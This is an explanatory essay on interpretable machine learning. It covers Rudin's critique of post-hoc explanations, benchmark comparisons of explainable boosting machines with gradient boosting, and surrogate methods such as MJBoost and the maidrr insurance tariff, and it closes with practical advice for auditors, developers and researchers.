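*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should train readable models from the start. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong. Someone who cannot tell which ones are wrong has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

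A surrogate can also reach the same predictions from different variables than the original model uses. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary reoffending score. Because the linear model depended on race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If the score is nonlinear in age, a linear model can use race to make up part of the difference. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

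Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate on tabular data with meaningful variables. On records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved the predictions significantly.

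Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that opaque models would rarely or never qualify for such decisions if deployers had to prove that no interpretable model was similarly accurate.

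### When nobody can replace the model

An auditor or a rejected applicant cannot choose the model. Rudin notes, for example, that the documentation for COMPAS suggests the model would be readable if its owner published it, but until then outsiders can only approximate it. In other cases the model still works, but the training data are gone or private, so there is nothing to train a replacement on. Even a good replacement does not explain decisions the old model has already made.

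An analyst who can query the model can also find out which of the surrogate's explanations are wrong. If the model gives an applicant a score of 612 and the surrogate gives 550, the surrogate's explanation fails for that applicant. A surrogate score of 610 suggests that the surrogate describes the case well, but two scores can agree by accident, so the analyst should also change the applicant's inputs and check that both scores respond alike. To address the problem of race, the analyst can change that input alone and see whether the model's score changes.

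Some models have a perfectly faithful explanation. A boosted ensemble of depth-two trees converts exactly into curves and surfaces, and so does a kernel machine with a polynomial kernel of degree two. By Rudin's definition, these models were already interpretable before the conversion, though their owners may not have known it.

Rudin's objection is therefore most convincing when a developer is free to choose the model. The developer then needs to know how much less accurate a readable model would be.

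### The accuracy of additive models

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) use FAST to choose the pairs for their surfaces. GAMI-Net uses a small neural network for each curve and surface, and considers a pair only if at least one of its variables has a main effect, so it can miss an XOR interaction. Boosted trees of depth two require only ordinary boosting software with the maximum depth set to two.

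*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares models on 51 datasets and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should do better in ten out of eleven comparisons. The table gives ratings from late October 2026, reported in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). LightGBM and CatBoost are gradient boosting programs like XGBoost. "Tuned" means that the benchmark also searched for good settings and combined the best versions.

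| Model | All datasets, default | All datasets, tuned | Regression, default | Regression, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 | 1,043 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,359 | 1,212 | 1,444 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,411 | 1,233 | 1,515 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,400 | 1,409 | 1,521 |

With default settings, EBM performs about as well overall as XGBoost and LightGBM, but it gains less from tuning. Tuned LightGBM should beat tuned EBM about 71% of the time overall and 89% of the time in regression, although the regression ratings come from only 13 datasets and are uncertain. Ordinary boosting is well behind the leading pretrained models for tables, the best of which is rated 1,957 overall.

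Ratings do not show the size of the differences, which are often tiny in classification. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.909 for LightGBM and 0.908 for EBM on 24 real datasets. EBM can also lead in regression when the datasets are small. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks EBM ahead of XGBoost on average, using datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten variables.

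In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best on regression tasks, but no method was consistently best on classification tasks. A developer with a classification task therefore has to try several methods.

Additive models may also cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, removed a region of the input space from the training data of 40 regression datasets and tested models in that region. Their pairwise spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. But the spline model includes a surface for every pair of variables, so it would be hard to read when there are many.

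### How much lies beyond pairs

A boosting method from November 2026 can measure what a pairwise model leaves out. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, call it MJBoost. Each round adds one unit of the form

g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …),

where g and every φ are smooth curves. If g is a straight line, the unit is additive. If g bends, the variables inside it can interact. The product x₁x₂ takes two units, because it equals ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

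This form makes the functional ANOVA decomposition easy to compute. A unit depends on the averaged-out variables only through the sum of their φ values, so averaging requires the distribution of that one sum instead of a joint distribution over many variables. This gives every main effect and pairwise interaction without random sampling, and the remainder is the higher-order part. The calculation treats the inputs as independent.

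On 35 regression datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced a median of 99.2% of the fitted model's variance. Removing the higher-order part raised the typical test error by a median of 4.1%, but by between 252% and 1,981% on four datasets. A small higher-order part can matter this much when the full model is very accurate. Suppose the higher-order part carries 0.8% of the variance. If the full model's squared error is 20% of the variance, removing that part raises the squared error to 20.8%, which hardly matters. If the squared error is only 0.1%, it rises to 0.9%, and the typical error, its square root, triples.

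Refitting can be more accurate than dropping terms, as a dataset on the noise of aircraft wing sections shows. Main effects and pairs explained 84% of the MJBoost model's variance. Dropping the higher-order part raised the model's typical error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels, but an EBM trained directly on the data had an error of 1.55. The decomposition assumes independent inputs, whereas the EBM's curves and surfaces can use correlations in the data to capture part of the higher-order effects. A pairwise surrogate can therefore probably explain more than 84% of the model's variance on real data.

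MJBoost had a significantly lower error than EBM on 21 of the 35 datasets and a higher one on two. It was better than tuned LightGBM on 10 and worse on 12. Cheon and colleagues used EBM's default settings but chose some of MJBoost's by cross-validation, so tuning may explain part of MJBoost's lead over EBM. MJBoost took nearly twice as much computing time as EBM.

### Separate curves for separate regions

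Locally additive models replace surfaces with several curves per variable. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the training has three steps:

1. Train an XGBoost model on the data.
2. For each variable with strong interactions, find splits on other variables that make its effect more uniform within each region. Keep only the splits that help an additive surrogate follow XGBoost.
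3. Fit one curve per region to the true labels.

In the bike rental model, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A region can also depend on two other variables at once, which no pairwise surface can represent. On a synthetic function with this kind of dependence, the method reached an R² of 0.990, compared with 0.711 for an EBM with pairs.

On real data, the method was less accurate than EBM with pairs on 11 of 24 datasets and more accurate on one. It cannot find an interaction that XGBoost missed. The curves can also omit jumps in the prediction, because changing one variable may switch the curve that applies to another. For instance, when the hour passes 6:30, a different temperature curve applies, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour curve does not show. In the user study, participants answered 54% of questions correctly with these curves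 and 34% with heatmaps.

### Learning from outputs or from labels

A trained model's outputs are often easier to learn from than the original labels. A borrower with a 30% risk of default is recorded as 0 or 1, whereas a good model returns something close to 0.3. The analyst can also query the model on any number of inputs. But the model itself learned from those noisy labels, and a surrogate copies its mistakes.

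An additive surrogate trained on a model's outputs can be more accurate than an additive model trained on the labels if labels are limited and the original model's main effects are accurate. Suppose the inputs are independent, the true function is additive and the label noise has a variance of 1. Fitting 100 coefficients to 1,000 labels by least squares gives an expected squared error of about 100/1,000, or 0.10. Suppose the trained model has an error of 0.12, with 0.08 from false interactions and 0.04 from errors in its main effects. An additive surrogate with plenty of queries leaves out the false interactions, so its error is only 0.04. If the model's main effects had an error of 0.15 instead, training on the labels would be better. With 10,000 labels, the direct fit's error would fall to about 0.01, so the surrogate would be better only if the error in the model's main effects were below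 that. In the GEF test with an additive true function, the surrogate predicted the labels slightly better than the ensemble it explained.

Jia and colleagues combine the two sources by using a large pretrained model to choose the interactions and then training an EBM on the labels. In their regression tests, this method had an average rank of 3.5 among nine ways of choosing interactions, compared with 4.6 for FAST. The resulting EBM is a readable predictor, but it does not explain the pretrained model.

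### From a boosting model to an insurance tariff

Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable and Data-driven suRRogates suited for highly regulated industries*, built a similar combination for insurers, who have to document their prices to regulators. Their method, maidrr, turns a boosting model into a generalised linear model (GLM), which here multiplies a base claim rate by one factor for each characteristic of the customer:

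1. Calculate the boosting model's partial dependence curves, and group values that have similar effects. In a Belgian portfolio, this reduced 80 postal areas to 15 groups.
2. Use the H-statistic to shortlist interactions, and group their values in the same way.
3. Fit the GLM to the original claims, using the groups as inputs. Cross-validation on the claims decides how fine the groups are.

The tests used six motor insurance datasets, each with between 67,856 and 677,925 policyholders. The table gives averages over the six. The last column shows how much worse each surrogate predicted claims than the boosting model did, measured by Poisson deviance, a standard error measure for counts.

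| Surrogate | R² against the boosting model | Increase in error on claims |
|---|---|---|
| maidrr | 0.905 | 0.7% |
| Decision tree, depth up to four | 0.784 | 2.0% |
| Linear model | 0.746 | 4.8% |

The GLM is a plausible replacement for the boosting model because it is only slightly less accurate, but their predictions can differ a lot for individual customers. For a hypothetical high-risk driver, the boosting model predicted 0.30 claims a year and the GLM 0.44. If the price is proportional to predicted claims, this driver would pay 44% more under the GLM. An auditor of the boosting model would want a closer surrogate. The boosting model's trees had a depth of only two, so it could be converted exactly into curves and surfaces on the logarithmic scale.

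### Choosing by situation

An audit should explain the model that made the decisions, so the auditor should fit the surrogate to that model's outputs rather than to the labels. If the auditor can see the model's structure, an exact calculation is better than a fitted surrogate. Otherwise, the report should give the surrogate's R² on real rows, its error for each relevant group, and its error for any individual case discussed. To test whether the model uses a sensitive variable, the auditor should change that variable directly and check whether the model's output changes, because a curve fitted to correlated data may mislead.

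An organisation that wants to use a readable model should first train one on the labels. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive ones and measuring how much each step improves performance. If tuned boosting is only slightly more accurate than an EBM or a depth-two ensemble on the same test data, the readable model is the better choice. If the gap is large, the developer can look for missing interactions or use the stronger model to identify candidates. Before switching, the organisation should compare the old and new predictions for each customer, because models with similar average accuracy can give the same customer very different predictions.

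A developer who is debugging a model usually has both the model and the data, and can fit one additive model to the model's outputs and another to the labels, then compare them, as Tan and colleagues did for risk scores. A strange bump that appears only in the curves fitted to the outputs probably comes from the model's training. A bump that appears in both sets of curves may come from the data, for instance from a coding error. The developer should avoid smoothing the curves too heavily, because this can hide a sudden jump that may be the fault they are looking for.

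In scientific work, knowing whether an effect is real matters more than matching one model's predictions. A researcher should train additive models on the data, repeat the fit on resampled rows and with a different type of model, and give most weight to effects that recur and improve predictions on new data. When two inputs are strongly correlated, even a stable curve for one may reflect the effect of the other.

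An effect curve alone is not evidence of cause in any of these situations. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so a curve could correctly show a higher predicted risk for these images, but switching machines would not make anyone healthier. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a rule-based additive model, warns against treating its learned rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds without validation by experts in the field. To claim that changing an input would change the outcome, a researcher needs an experiment or a defensible account of what else could have produced the pattern.
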